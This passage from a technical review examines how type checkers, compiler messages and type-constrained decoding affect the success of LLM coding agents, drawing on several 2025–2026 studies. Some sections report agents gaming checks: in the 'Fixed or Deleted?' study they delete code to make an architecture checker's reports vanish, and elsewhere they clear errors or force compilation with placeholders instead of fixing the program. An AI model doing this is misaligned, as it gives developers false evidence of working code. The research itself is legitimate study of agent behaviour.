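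Xu's samples were small, with only six bug reports in the file-finding test. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports more favourable results on SWE-bench Verified, where a Python language server improved the performance of two open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7. Both studies concern code search, so they measure the benefit of a type system's information, not of its error messages.

### After every edit or at the end

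The Pyrefly team got its best results by running the type checker after every edit. When it ran the checker only at the end of a task, the models never went back to fix anything. These results conflict with the team's earlier advice, from April 2026, to tell agents to run the checker before finishing a feature and, if that didn't work reliably, to add a "hook" that runs it whenever an agent is about to stop.

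A hook of this kind may still work better than the late checks in the experiment. In Into's example for Claude Code, the hook passes the errors back before the agent can finish, giving it another chance to fix them. It's unclear from the Pyrefly transcript whether the experiment's late checks did the same.

Armin Ronacher, the developer of the Python web framework Flask, had less success with either timing. *In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025) describes agents that checked types only after getting their code running, then sometimes kept trying to fix the errors without making progress. This used up much of the context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Checking after every edit used even more. Overall, Ronacher's agents did worse with type checking than without it.

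The amount of context that repeated checks use depends on the size of the change. Into gives the example of adding an argument to a function with 47 calls. After the agent changes the function, the checker reports 47 errors. If the agent then fixes one call at a time and gets the full list of remaining errors after each edit, it receives

47 + 46 + … + 1 = 47 × 48 / 2 = 1,128 messages.

Assuming 40 tokens per message, this comes to about 45,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 2,000 for the first list alone. The first list shows the agent which calls to update, but most of the later messages repeat it. For a bug fix that changes ten lines in one file, a check after every edit would add little text.

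This could explain part of the disagreement, since most fixes in SWE-bench-style tasks are small. Ronacher used models from the summer of 2025 and gave no figures, so the report is best read as an experienced programmer's observation. The models' age matters less for the problem of wasted context, which doesn't depend on how well a model understands the errors.

Software can limit the repetition. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a system that automatically shows agents new errors after relevant edits. It first ranks the errors, removes duplicates and limits the number shown per file and in total. In the example above, a limit of ten messages per check would reduce the total from 1,128 to 425. For projects with many old errors, Pyrefly has a command that adds a comment to suppress each one, so that an agent sees only the errors it introduces. This might prevent the distractions that Meta's agents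 faced on SWE-bench Verified, but it also hides any old errors that are relevant to the task.

In Ronacher's experience, agents struggled with libraries that use elaborate TypeScript types and with errors from Python checkers other than mypy, but did much better with Go, whose types are simpler. Ronacher suggested that a model often needs only a rough idea of what a value is, which fits the view that annotations give a model useful information even when no type checker enforces them.

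### How the errors reach the model

Whether a model acts on an error can depend on where the error appears. According to bernat.tech, the models in Meta's experiments ignored type errors that came in the same message as the result of an edit, but acted on them when they arrived in a new message. Other systems use the arrangement that worked less well for Meta. For example, the system in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) runs a quick check for syntax errors and undefined names after each edit to a Python file and appends the findings to the edit's result. The study kept this feature on in all its experiments, so it doesn't estimate how much the feature helps.

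Models also responded differently to the same errors. Claude tended to fix every error it saw, which helped in clean code but wasted effort in code with many irrelevant errors. OpenAI's Codex model focused on its task and ignored type errors unless the software made it address them. The same setup could therefore show one model too many errors and have no effect on another. The Pyrefly team expects these tendencies to change with newer models.

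Its results also come from a simple custom agent that the team designed to run the checker automatically, so that they could control how the models received errors. A developer who only installs a checker alongside an ordinary coding agent may not get the same gain.

Errors can reach an agent as the text output of a command or through a language server. Ronacher and Into both prefer the command. Ronacher found that language servers slowed agents down and filled their context with text they couldn't use. Into points out that a language server may send its errors in several batches, with no standard signal that the last one has arrived. If an agent reads them too early, it may miss an error or try to fix one that its latest edit has already removed.

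Amazon reports better results from building the connection into its Kiro editor. The diagnostics take less than 35 milliseconds. After Amazon introduced them, Kiro's agents ran 29 per cent fewer commands because they relied less on full builds and tests. The figure compares several days of use before and after the change. Amazon sells Kiro, and fewer commands don't necessarily mean more correct programs.

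The strictest arrangement is to stop an agent from finishing until the errors are gone. Kiro mentions experiments, without identifying them, in which this reduced the acceptance of incorrect code from about 90 to 8 per cent. The agent then has to deal with the errors, but it can do so without fixing the program.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested a different kind of checker, a commercial tool that reports violations of a project's architecture rules, such as which parts of a program may depend on which others. Three models had to repair code that broke these rules. With the checker's reports, they repaired 43 to 48 percentage points more of the violations, counting only programs that compiled. This is about ten times Meta's gain, but every task here was a violation that the checker could report, so p in the formula was 1.

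Agents could also make a report disappear by deleting the code that caused it. The checker had a feature to detect this. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the feature turned off, deletions out of 125 runs per model rose from 7 to 19 for Claude Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Claude Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Claude Fable.

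## What agents learn from type-error messages

A type checker and a test can expose the same mistake but give an agent different information about it. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) planted a mistake in the function below and measured how well agents could repair it with different kinds of feedback. The function is written in Shplait, a typed language that infers most types as OCaml does. The code is slightly simplified and omits two fields the function doesn't use.

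```
fun avl_inorder(tree):
  match tree
  | avl_empty(): []
  | avl_node(k, l, r):
      cons(avl_inorder(l), cons(k, avl_inorder(r)))
```

The function should list the keys of a search tree in order. An empty tree gives the empty list, `[]`. Any other tree has a key `k`, a left part `l` with the smaller keys and a right part `r` with the larger ones. `cons` puts one item at the front of a list, while `append` joins two lists. The first `cons` should be `append` because `avl_inorder(l)` is a list, not a single key.

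With the type checker off, the program runs and 8 of its 70 tests fail. One failing test expects `[5]`, but the function returns `[[], 5]`. An agent can see the extra empty list in the result, but it has to work backwards to find the code that put it there.

With the checker on, the program doesn't run, and the agent gets the message "Int vs. Listof(Int)". This means the program uses a whole number where it needs a list of whole numbers, or the reverse. The message can also include where the checker found the conflict, but it doesn't include the correct result, `[5]`, so the agent has to work out from the code what the function is for.

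### How type inference can point to the wrong line

Most type checkers go through a program piece by piece, collecting information about types, and stop at the first contradiction. As *The Chameleon Type Debugger (Tool Demonstration)* explains, the error message usually gives the last place the checker visited. For `avl_inorder`, the steps could go like this:

1. The first branch returns `[]`, so the function returns a list of something.
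2. The declaration of the tree type gives `k` the type Int.
3. The inner `cons` puts `k` at the front of `avl_inorder(r)`, so the function returns a list of Ints.
4. The outer `cons` therefore needs an Int as its first argument, but `avl_inorder(l)` is a list of Ints. The checker stops here, at the mistake.

A checker that started with the outer `cons` could stop at a different place. Because `avl_inorder(l)` is a list, the checker would infer that the outer `cons` builds a list of lists, so `k` must also be a list. But `k` is declared as an Int, so the checker would stop at `k`, even though `k` is correct.

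No order of steps avoids this problem, because the checker has no information about what the programmer meant to write. If the two branches of an `if` return different types, either branch could be the wrong one. *Improving Type Error Messages in OCaml* (2015) points out that an arbitrary choice can distract a programmer from the real mistake.

According to *Modernizing SMT-Based Type Error Localization* (2024), the place where the compiler fails is usually not the place to fix. *On Practical SMT-Based Type Error Localization* (2015) makes the milder claim that the real mistake is often elsewhere. In the Shplait experiment, Krishnamurthi and Flatt saw no obvious link between how far the reported location was from the real mistake and how often the agent fixed the mistake, but they did not calculate a correlation.

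These sources all concern languages in which programmers can leave out most type annotations. When a type is annotated, the checker takes it as given. In the TypeScript version of `total`, the declaration makes `price` a number, so the checker reports the error in `total("20", true)` at the call rather than inside the function. An agent working in TypeScript or Java should therefore get fewer misleading error locations than one working in Shplait.

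### Sixty planted errors and four kinds of feedback

Krishnamurthi used Claude to help write ten Shplait programs, including the search tree, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and a small parser. Each program had six faulty versions, each with one type error that made at least five tests fail. The agent was Aider, an open-source coding tool, running Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a fairly small open-weight model.

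The agent got one of four kinds of feedback:

- In the first condition, the type checker was off and the agent saw only the output of the failed tests.
- The barest type message gave the two clashing types.
- A fuller message added the place where the checker had found the conflict.
- The fullest message listed the expressions that had led to the conflict, with their locations.

The agent made ten attempts for each combination of error and feedback type, for a total of 2,400 trials. It was instructed to make the smallest change that would fix the error, and warned that the mistake might not be at the location given in the message. In the three typed conditions, the agent saw test results only after its program passed the type checker. A repair counted as successful if it passed all the tests and, in the typed conditions, the type checker.

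The table shows the share of repairs that succeeded, based on 600 trials per figure. The last two columns are from later runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku, names obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| Clashing types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| Types and one location | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
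| Types and all listed expressions | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

Qwen did better with each increase in the detail of the error messages. Most of its successes came on the first edit, so the fuller messages seem to have improved its first attempt more than its ability to fix a problem over several rounds. The type messages were also shorter than the test output. Qwen read about 11,400 tokens per trial with tests only, compared with 7,100 to 7,400 in the typed conditions.

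The search-tree error shown above is an exception to the trend. Qwen fixed it in 8 of 10 attempts with tests only and in all 10 with either of the shorter type messages, but in only 2 with the fullest one. The list in that message begins with two correct entries, `k` and its declared type, Int, and the faulty `cons` comes third. The first two entries may have distracted the model, though Krishnamurthi and Flatt don't analyse individual errors. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) similarly found that, in other repair tasks, giving a model more lines of code as context often led to worse repairs.

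The fullest message led to more successful repairs than tests alone for 35 of the 60 errors, fewer for 13 and the same number for 12. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the average gain is probably real for errors of this kind, but a longer message doesn't help with every error.

In the tests-only condition, turning the type checker off changed the standard for success as well as the feedback, since a repair no longer had to be well-typed. That should have made the task easier, yet Qwen did worst in this condition. However, the agent received raw test output, and a better summary of the failures might have narrowed the gap. Krishnamurthi and Flatt call the work very preliminary and say that their results can't be generalised.

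### A stronger model, with and without meaningful names

Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs whatever feedback it received, which left little room for improvement. Its failure rate still fell from 7.2 per cent with test feedback alone to 4.3 per cent with the fullest message. The programs implement well-known algorithms that probably appeared many times in the model's training data, and names such as `avl_inorder` show what each function is for.

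To make the task harder, the researchers replaced all the names defined in the programs with meaningless two-letter ones, so that `avl_height(t)`, for example, became `aj(cu)`. Haiku still identified the algorithm sometimes, and in one trial it wrote that the code seemed to implement Dijkstra's algorithm. But its success rate fell by about 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the feedback it received.

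With names obfuscated, agents given the barest type message did worse than agents given only tests, at 54.0 against 62.8 per cent, possibly because tests show what the program should do. A model can infer from the name `avl_inorder` that the result should be a flat list of keys, so "Int vs. Listof(Int)" may be enough to find the mistake. If the name is `aj`, a failing test that shows `[[], 5]` instead of `[5]` is one of the few remaining clues, and agents in the typed conditions didn't see it until they had fixed the type error. Agents given either of the two fuller messages did better than those given only tests, perhaps because the locations made up for some of the missing information. Krishnamurthi and Flatt present the Haiku results only as possible starting points for future work.

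Stronger models may therefore need detailed messages mainly when they can't tell what the code is meant to do. Code in a company's repository probably falls between the two versions of the experiment, since it has meaningful names but the model hasn't seen it before. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better on both versions.

The results also affect the earlier formula for a checker's gain, p × m × r, which assumes that an agent repairs an error equally well from a type error and from a failed test. Without that assumption, there are two repair rates, and the formula becomes

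gain = p × (r_type − (1 − m) × r_test).

With a type checker, the agent sees every type error and repairs a share r_type of the programs. Without one, it sees only the share 1 − m that the tests expose, and repairs a share r_test of those. If r_type equals r_test, this reduces to the earlier formula.

In the Shplait experiment, the tests exposed every error, so m is zero and the gain is p × (r_type − r_test). Suppose 8 per cent of programs have a type error, as in Mündler's experiment. At Qwen's repair rates, the fullest message would then add

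0.08 × (0.528 − 0.335) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points, to the solve rate. At Haiku's rates with ordinary names, it would add 0.2 points. A checker can thus be of some use even to an agent with thorough tests, but in this example the benefit nearly disappears with the stronger model.

### Does a well-typed repair work?

Many programmers in typed languages believe that once a program passes the type checker, it usually works. Krishnamurthi and Flatt report support for this from the Qwen trials, where 872 final programs in the typed conditions passed the checker and 854 of those (97.9 per cent) also passed all the tests.

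The figure may reflect how the researchers made the errors more than any property of typed languages. The main reason for caution, which the researchers themselves give, is that each program was correct until they planted a single type error, so an agent that undid the change restored a correct program. The prompt also asked for a minimal change, which discouraged the agent from introducing new mistakes.

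The count of well-typed programs that failed their tests may also be incomplete. It is 18, the same as the number of typed trials that ran out of time with such a program. In another 811 typed trials, the agent made at least one edit and then stopped or reached its retry limit, and the published results don't show whether those final programs were well-typed. Among the trials that ran out of time after an edit, 18 of 49 ended with a well-typed program that failed its tests. If the same proportion held for the 811, the figure would fall from 97.9 to about 73 per cent.

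The figure is much lower when models repair their own mistakes. In the census by Nogueira and colleagues, only 12 per cent of the programs that no longer had a type clash after feedback passed all the tests, though some of the others may still have had a different compilation error. One of the seven models was the same Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, so the difference between 12 and 97.9 per cent probably comes more from the programs, which the models had written from scratch, than from the models.

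*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied build failures from a company's own software, including type errors, syntax errors and missing declarations. The best agent's code compiled in 90 per cent of 400 cases, but it both compiled and did the same as the developer's fix in only 53 per cent, so about four in ten compiling repairs were wrong. An agent can get code to compile by, for example, deleting the part that causes the error or replacing it with a placeholder. The programs had no tests, so another language model judged whether the repairs were correct, and some of its judgements may be mistaken.

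The Shplait result is most relevant to changes in code that already works. If an agent adds a parameter to a function and updates every call, the type errors come from that one change, and the rest of the program was correct beforehand. Passing the checker is much weaker evidence that the code is correct when the agent has just written the whole program.

### Locations and alternatives

The fuller Shplait messages added places to look, but a message can also list possible corrections. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested these two kinds of information separately, using text adventure games instead of code. In each of 50 games, a model wrote a plan of up to four commands, such as "go east" and "open chest". If a command was impossible, the model got feedback and could try again, up to four attempts in total.

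| Feedback after an impossible command | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Labelled location and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Location, rejected command and possible commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same information in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Most of the gain came from the list of possible commands. In one game, Qwen tried to open a chest that was already open. The original message was only that command 1 was not admissible. The fuller feedback listed 12 commands that would work at that point, including the goal, taking a spork from the chest. Qwen used that command in its next plan and won.

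Extra attempts hardly helped a model that got only the original message. In a subset of 15 games, Qwen won 4 with four attempts and still only 4 with eight. It made little difference whether the information came as prose or in labelled fields. (Ray and Goyal call these fields "typed", but they have nothing to do with a type system.)

These games were much simpler than programming. The goal was only two steps away, so a list of 12 commands could contain most of the answer. Ray and Goyal also tried 15 HumanEval problems, but every first answer passed the one test the agent could see, so the agent saw no failure to repair. One answer failed the hidden tests, and better feedback could not have helped fix it.

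Some compilers do suggest alternatives. If a programmer writes `parcel.prise`, TypeScript reports that the property doesn't exist and suggests `price`. It can do this because the type of `parcel` lists all its properties. For an invented method, a checker could list the methods that exist, much like listing the commands that work in a game. In the search-tree example, the checker is less able to suggest a fix, because many different changes would make the types agree and it can't determine which of them would list the keys correctly.

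A model may also repair a mistake without useful feedback. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to repair 50 Java programs that didn't compile. It succeeded in 94 per cent of cases when given the compiler's message and in 92 per cent when told only "The code is wrong. Please fix it."

This is weak evidence about type errors, because 92 per cent of the planted mistakes were syntax errors and only about four were type errors. GPT-4o mini had also planted the mistakes itself, which may have made them easier for it to recognise. In student programs, type errors were harder to repair than syntax errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on an OCaml course, Llama 3.3 70B repaired 60 per cent of the type errors and Llama 3.1 8B repaired 41 per cent.

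Lalonde and colleagues found that test results were the most useful feedback for repairing Python programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 67 per cent of the programs when given test results, 63 per cent when told only that the code was wrong, and 56 per cent when given messages from Pylint, a tool that looks for errors and poor style. The order was the same for GPT-4o. Pylint isn't a type checker in the usual sense, but the result also suggests that a message about the wrong problem can be worse than none, as with the irrelevant type errors that distracted agents in the Pyrefly team's experiments.

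### Compiler feedback from C to Rust

Compiler messages can help models write code that compiles. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tested 16 models on 699 small C tasks. Each model had up to five attempts per task and received the compiler's messages after each failure. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. But the study didn't test whether the programs did what the tasks required, so the gain in correct programs could be much smaller.

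Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*. They had models translate 50 C files into Rust, 30 of them from the car-parts maker Bosch, where most of the researchers work. After each attempt, the system ran the Rust compiler and a style checker. If the code passed, the system ran the C and Rust versions on the same automatically generated inputs and compared the results (differential fuzzing). The model received any errors or differences and tried again.

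The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini as pass@5, the chance that at least one of five separate runs succeeds.

| Attempts allowed per run | Compiled | Compiled and behaved like the C code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 78% |
| 5 | 100% | 79% |

The first round of feedback raised the share of successful translations by 9 percentage points, and three more rounds added only one more point. After all four rounds, the code compiled for every file, but about a fifth of the files still had no translation that behaved like the original. Most of those failures were in larger files.

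The 9 points measure the combined effect of compiler errors, style warnings, and examples of inputs on which the two versions differed. Some of the compiler errors would have come from Rust's ownership rules rather than mismatched types. To isolate the effect of type-error messages, the researchers would have had to withhold each kind of message in turn, as Krishnamurthi and Flatt did.

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, also found that compilation errors were easier to repair than wrong answers. They gave four models up to ten attempts at 32 difficult LeetCode problems. In Java, the next attempt passed more tests after 15 of 17 compilation errors, but after only 35 per cent of 612 wrong answers. This was despite the feedback on a wrong answer including the input, the expected output and the actual output. Clearer messages can't explain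 the whole difference, because a wrong answer often means that the whole approach is wrong. Compilation errors were only about 2 per cent of the Java failures.

Feedback narrowed the gap between models in the Rust experiment. On single runs without feedback, GPT-4o mini succeeded about 50 per cent more often than Phi-4, a smaller open-weight model. With feedback, its lead shrank to 13 per cent. Weiss and colleagues also tested two stronger models, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, which reason through a problem before they answer. The first round of feedback improved their results by about 20 per cent, a gain similar to that of the older models.

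## Enforcing types while the code is being generated

A compiler reports a mistake only after the model has written it, and often a good deal of code that depends on it. Constrained decoding acts earlier, by blocking any token that would make it impossible to complete a valid program. It doesn't change the model or give it feedback explaining why a token was blocked.

### The sample-and-check loop

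Mündler and colleagues describe the procedure as ordinary generation with an extra loop inside it:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities.
3. A checker tests whether the program so far, with this token added, could still grow into a valid program.
4. If it could, the software appends the token and the model moves on. If not, the software sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others and returns to step 2.

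The software accepts the end marker only when the program is already valid. The inner loop always finds a token it can accept, because at least one character can come next in any program that can still become valid, and the vocabulary includes every common character. When the software blocks a token, it has to check another one but doesn't have to run the model again.

An ordinary type checker can't do step 3. If L is the set of valid programs, a compiler decides whether a text s belongs to L. The loop has to decide whether s belongs to the prefix language of L, which is

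Lᵖ = { s : there is a text t such that s followed by t is in L }.

Most half-written programs are outside L, including those that the model is about to finish correctly. Mündler's team gives this example, based on an MBPP problem:

```ts
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The TypeScript compiler would reject this text because brackets are missing. Adding them would still leave a type error, because `parseInt` takes a string and `num` is a number. But `parseInt(num.toString())` is well-typed and begins with the same text. A checker for the prefix language therefore has to consider everything that could come next.

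| Next piece of text | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | No | A bracket is still open |
| `ber` | No | No variable named `number` exists |
| `()` | No | A number can't be called like a function |
| `, 10)` | No | The first argument would end as a number |
| `.toString()` | Yes | The argument becomes a string |

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`. A syntax check alone would have blocked only a semicolon. Even perfect enforcement of syntax would have prevented few of the compilation errors in these experiments, because 94 per cent of them were type errors.

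### Earlier uses of types during generation

In *Monitor-Guided Decoding of Code LMs with Static Analysis of Repository Context*, Agrawal, Kanade and colleagues (2023) intervened only where a Java program reached a dot after an object. Their software looked up the object's fields and methods and blocked every token that didn't fit one of those names. This prevents invented methods, even when the object's type is defined in another file that the model hasn't been given.

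Agrawal's team tried the method on 100 Java projects published after the models' training data ended. With six attempts per task, the chance that at least one compiled rose from 60 to 73 per cent for SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and from 63 to 74 per cent for OpenAI's much larger text-davinci-003. The code's agreement with what the developers had written rose much less, from 32 to 34 per cent for SantaCoder. The team didn't run tests on the generated code, so the effect on correctness is unknown.

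Blinn and colleagues (2024) used typed holes, which are placeholders for missing code whose expected type the checker can determine. According to Mündler's team, Blinn's group gave the model this type information as extra context but did not block code that didn't match it.

### The prefix automaton and the type search

Mündler and colleagues built a checker that works at every position in a program, not just after a dot. The checker is an automaton, a procedure that reads text one character at a time and moves between states. It can be in several states at once, because `num` might be a complete name or the start of a longer one. They designed it so that every state it can reach leads to at least one complete, well-typed program. The software tests a token by feeding its characters to the automaton, and blocks the token if no state remains.

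The states carry a type environment, a list of the names in scope and their types. In the example, the environment starts with built-in functions such as `isNaN` and `parseInt`. The function's first line adds `text` as a string, and the next line adds `num` as a number. When the automaton reads `parseInt(`, it looks up the function and records that the first argument must be a string. After reading `num`, it has a number, so it must determine whether a further operation could turn that number into a string.

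It does this by searching a graph whose points are types and whose arrows are operations:

```
number  --.toString-->  () => string  --()-->  string
```

A number's `.toString` member is a function that takes no arguments and returns a string, so calling it turns the number into a string. Because this route from number to string exists, the automaton allows the dot and then the letters of `toString`. TypeScript has other ways to turn a number into a string, such as `toFixed()`. The model's probabilities, rather than the search, determine which one is used, and CodeLlama gave `toString` a higher probability.

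The automaton also has to handle unfinished names. Suppose a program has declared `x` as a number and `xy` as a string, and the next argument must be a string. The automaton has to allow `x`, because a `y` could follow.

The search could go on forever, because functions have methods too, and some of these return further functions. The researchers therefore stop it from exploring most types more complex than both the starting type and the goal, so the automaton may block an unusual but valid program. They accepted this to guarantee that it never allows an ill-typed program, which they proved for a small core language.

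The TypeScript version has no such proof, but the team wrote about 400 tests for it and often compared it with the official compiler. It covers only part of the language and has about 11,000 lines of Python, compared with more than 427,000 lines in the compiler. It also requires some annotations that TypeScript leaves optional, such as types for all function parameters.

### Fewer compilation errors but few extra solutions

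The team tested six models from 2023 and 2024. Because the tool doesn't support all of TypeScript, each model first wrote a program without constraints, and the researchers generated a new one with constraints only if the first one didn't compile.

The table combines the results for HumanEval and MBPP. Each of the six models wrote 1,020 programs from scratch. Across all six models, 540 programs failed to compile, and each model tried to repair all 540. The numbers of correct programs are calculated from the published percentages.

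| Model | Did not compile: free → typed | Correct: free → typed | Correct repairs: free → typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 170 → 71 | 340 → 355 | 64 → 117 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75 → 23 | 611 → 630 | 130 → 181 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35 → 9 | 713 → 730 | 209 → 232 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 58 → 24 | 689 → 710 | 226 → 255 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 166 → 69 | 423 → 451 | 90 → 146 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36 → 15 | 799 → 814 | 310 → 342 |
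| All six | 540 → 211 | 3,575 → 3,690 | 1,029 → 1,273 |

Mündler and colleagues report that the constraints more than halved compilation errors in synthesis (writing from scratch) and translation from Python. In relative terms, the number of correct programs rose by 3.5 to 5.5 per cent in these two tasks, depending on the benchmark, and the number of correct repairs rose by 37 per cent. The solve rate rose by an average of about 1.9 percentage points for synthesis, 3.2 for translation and 7.6 for repair.

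The drop in compilation errors looks much larger than the gain in correct programs partly because the two percentages have different bases. In synthesis, 8.8 per cent of the programs didn't compile. The constraints fixed 61 per cent of these, and 35 per cent of the fixed programs were correct. Without constraints, the models solved 58.4 per cent of the tasks, so the relative gain is

(0.088 × 0.61 × 0.35) / 0.584 ≈ 0.032,

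or 3.2 per cent. (Averaging the models' separate gains gives the published 3.5.) Most of the wrong programs had compiled from the start, and the constraints never touched them.

The gain is larger for repair because every program in that task started out broken. The 37 per cent is also an average of relative gains, so the weakest models strongly influence it. Gemma 2 2B went from 64 to 117 correct repairs, an increase of 83 per cent, while Qwen2.5 32B improved by 10 per cent. The total number of correct repairs across all models rose by 24 per cent.

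The additional programs that compiled under the constraints were more often correct for strong models. For Gemma 2 2B, 15 of the 99 additional programs were correct, compared with 17 of 26 for Gemma 2 27B and 15 of 21 for Qwen. But the strong models had far fewer errors to fix.

Many of the remaining compilation errors came from programs that the model never finished writing. In one case, the automaton stopped CodeLlama from calling `.sort` on a number. The model wrote `.toString` instead and then kept adding string operations until it ran out of time. The checks also slowed generation, adding 39 per cent to the typical time on HumanEval and 52 per cent on MBPP. The delay would have been much longer if the checks had often blocked tokens, but they accepted Gemma 2 2B's first choice 99.4 per cent of the time.

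### The effect of a second attempt

The team used constraints only after a program had failed to compile, so every constrained program was a second attempt. Some of the failed programs would probably have compiled on a second try without constraints. The experiment has no comparison group of unconstrained retries, so the gains in the table combine the effect of the types with the effect of trying again.

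A rough estimate from the repair task suggests that one round of compiler feedback corrects about as many programs as enforcing types. Given the compiler's message but no constraints, the models correctly repaired between 12 per cent (Gemma 2 2B) and 57 per cent (Qwen) of the broken programs. If each model had repaired its own failures from the synthesis task at the same rate, about 124 of the 540 would have become correct, compared with 115 when the models started again with constraints.

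The same calculation for repair with constraints gives about 172, so the two methods may work better together. These figures are estimates, because each model repaired a mixture of its own and other models' programs. The constrained repairs also included an extra attempt whenever the unconstrained repair didn't compile.

### Constraining every program

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same tool on the same six models, but applied the constraints to every program from the first token. ("Alignment" here means how well the constraints match the programming language and the programs a model tends to write.) They ran each HumanEval problem ten times at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. These are the results at the lowest temperature:

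| Model | Correct, free | Correct, typed | Compiled, free | Compiled, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

Every model solved more problems with free generation than with constrained generation. Counting the other temperatures and a smaller set of runs on MBPP, free generation was significantly better in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no clear difference. This is consistent with the results of Mündler's team, who kept every freely generated program that compiled. Their constraints could replace only programs that had failed to compile, so they couldn't lower the score.

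The main problem was that the tool blocks valid TypeScript. It would have rejected 982 (23 per cent) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. Many programs call a function that they define further down, which TypeScript allows, but the automaton accepts only names that have already appeared.

One HumanEval problem is to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without constraints, the model's solution calls `isPalindrome` and defines it below. With constraints, the automaton blocks the name after `is`, and the model completes it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program type-checks but is incorrect. In other runs, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it reached the time or length limit.

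Supporting such calls would make the checker less useful in another way. It could no longer block an invented function when the model writes it, because the function might be defined later. It would have to track the missing definition and make sure the model supplies one before finishing.

### How blocking tokens changes what a model writes

Even a perfect checker can make a model produce programs it would otherwise rarely write. Suppose a model starts a line with `is` 90 per cent of the time and with `let` 10 per cent of the time. After `is`, it would write `Palindrome` 99 per cent of the time and `NaN` 1 per cent of the time, but the checker blocks `Palindrome`. After `let`, it always writes something valid.

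One way to get only valid programs is to generate freely and throw away the invalid ones, which is called rejection sampling. Lines with `isNaN` would then make up

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 8 per cent

of the valid results. With constrained decoding, the software accepts `is` 90 per cent of the time, because `isNaN` is a possible continuation, and then has to complete it as `isNaN`. A line that the model would write less than 1 per cent of the time now appears 90 per cent of the time.

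These numbers are invented, but *AdapTrack* (2025) gives a real example. In one piece of code, a model assigned the function `matrix_power` a probability of 0.20 per cent. Constrained decoding raised that to 57.70 per cent, making it the most likely choice.

Biagiola and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by training two of the models to write programs that the tool accepts. Qwen's constrained solve rate on HumanEval rose from 72.3 to 77.6 per cent, still below the 82.0 per cent it achieved without constraints. The gap between constrained and unconstrained solve rates nearly closed for Gemma 2 2B, but mainly because the training made its unconstrained programs worse.

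The researchers also tested a checker that never blocks valid output. They used TOML, a format for configuration files that is simple enough for a complete grammar, and enforced only syntax. The share of files that exactly matched the expected answer rose from 31 to 48 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and from 40 to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5 per cent for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters. Without constraints, this model made syntax mistakes in only 0.2 per cent of cases, not counting timeouts, so there were almost no errors to prevent. When the researchers changed the grammar to forbid a space before the equals sign, which makes no difference to a file's meaning, the same model's score fell to 1.9 per cent.

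### Training a model to build the typing derivation

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TyFlow*, argue that blocking tokens doesn't teach a model anything about types. In their system, the model doesn't write the program as text. It builds a typing derivation, a step-by-step proof that a program is well-typed, and the software reads the program off the finished proof. One of their examples is a function that returns its Boolean input, applied to the value true. In TypeScript, this would be `((x: boolean) => x)(true)`. The model makes these choices:

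1. It picks the rule for calling a function. The program now has two gaps, a function and an argument, and their types must match.
2. For the first gap, it picks the rule for defining a function, which adds a parameter `x` and leaves a gap for the body.
3. For the body, it picks the rule for using a variable. Only `x` is in scope, and the model makes it a Boolean.
4. The argument must now be a Boolean too, and the model fills in `true`.

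At each step, the model's input includes the current gap, its required type and the variables in scope, so the model doesn't have to infer them from the earlier code. The software rejects any choice that breaks a typing rule.

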